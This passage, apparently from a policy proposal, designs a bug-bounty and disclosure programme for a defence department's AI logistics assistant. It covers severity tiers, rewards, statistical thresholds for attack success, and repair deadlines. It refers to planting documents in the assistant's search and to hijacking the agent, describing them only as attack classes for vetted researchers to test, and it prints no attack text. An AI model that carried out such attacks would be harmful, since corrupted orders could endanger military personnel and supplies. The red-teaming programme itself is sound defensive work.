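| Payment | A reward on confirmation, plus $1,000 for anyone who logs 20 hours of tests, including failures |
| Disclosure | Vendor and department receive reports together. Researchers may publish after a repair or after 120 days, without any attack text that still works. |

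| Severity | Effect on the mission | Successes needed in 20 | Reward | Triage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could stop a mission, endanger people or reveal troop movements | 2 | $10,000–20,000 | 1 day | Contain in 3 days, repair in 30 |
| Serious | Could delay supplies by more than a day | 5 | $2,000–5,000 | 5 days | 30 days |
| Minor | Wastes time, but staff would notice before approving an order | 10 | $250 | 10 days | 90 days |

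The assets include the surrounding software because an attack may depend on the model and a tool together. The records are invented to avoid exposing real ones, and 5,000 should be enough to make a planted document compete with others in a search. Forty researchers is a compromise between variety and the cost of vetting.

Most AI companies reject reports of false output. The logistics assistant's scope includes them because the department relies on the numbers, and staff can check a part number or quantity against the stock record. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), an early version of the proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. A wrong destination on an order fits that definition even if no attacker caused it. A rude poem may fit it too, but it would not affect supplies, so such reports go to the vendor.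 Overloading the system and deceiving staff are also out of scope because they would disrupt the test and show little about the model.

The trial counts allow for mistakes that happen by chance. If the assistant makes a certain mistake in 1% of sessions without any attack, the mistake has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 sessions, but only a 1.7% chance of appearing at least twice. Two successes in 20 sessions are therefore reasonable evidence that planted text is responsible. A critical attack that works 25% of the time would meet that threshold about 98% of the time, and one that works 10% of the time would meet it about 61% of the time. Less harmful attacks must work more often to justify the staff time. For repeated errors, 300 requests would nearly always expose one that occurs 3% of the time.

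The severity levels depend on the effect on the mission. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The article attributes the account to the department and quotes an expert who said an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot. A scale based only on the type of flaw would classify this as false output, which usually ranks near the bottom.

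The critical reward is higher than OpenAI's reported maximum of $7,500 for an agent hijack because researchers would have to pass vetting and learn an unfamiliar system. Rewards rise steeply with severity, which discourages people from collecting minor flaws. The $1,000 payment works out at $50 an hour and gives researchers a reason to record failed attacks. If a round produced two critical, eight serious and 20 minor findings, each paid at the middle of its band, rewards would cost $63,000 and the hourly payments up to $40,000. If overhead again matched what researchers received, the round would cost about $206,000.

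At three minutes a session, checking one report of planted text would take an hour, so two triagers could meet the deadlines unless most of the reports arrived at once. The three-day limit for containing a critical flaw matches the shortest deadline in a new CISA directive described in Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*. Such directives do not bind the Pentagon, but the limit is a sensible benchmark, because attackers exploited one flaw, found by an AI agent, within four days of its publication. The 30-day limit for the repair is shorter than the median of 43 days between disclosure and a patch cited in Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won’t stop breaches on its own* (2026). The department could meet the three-day limit without the vendor by switching off the ordering tool and having staff fill in the orders themselves.
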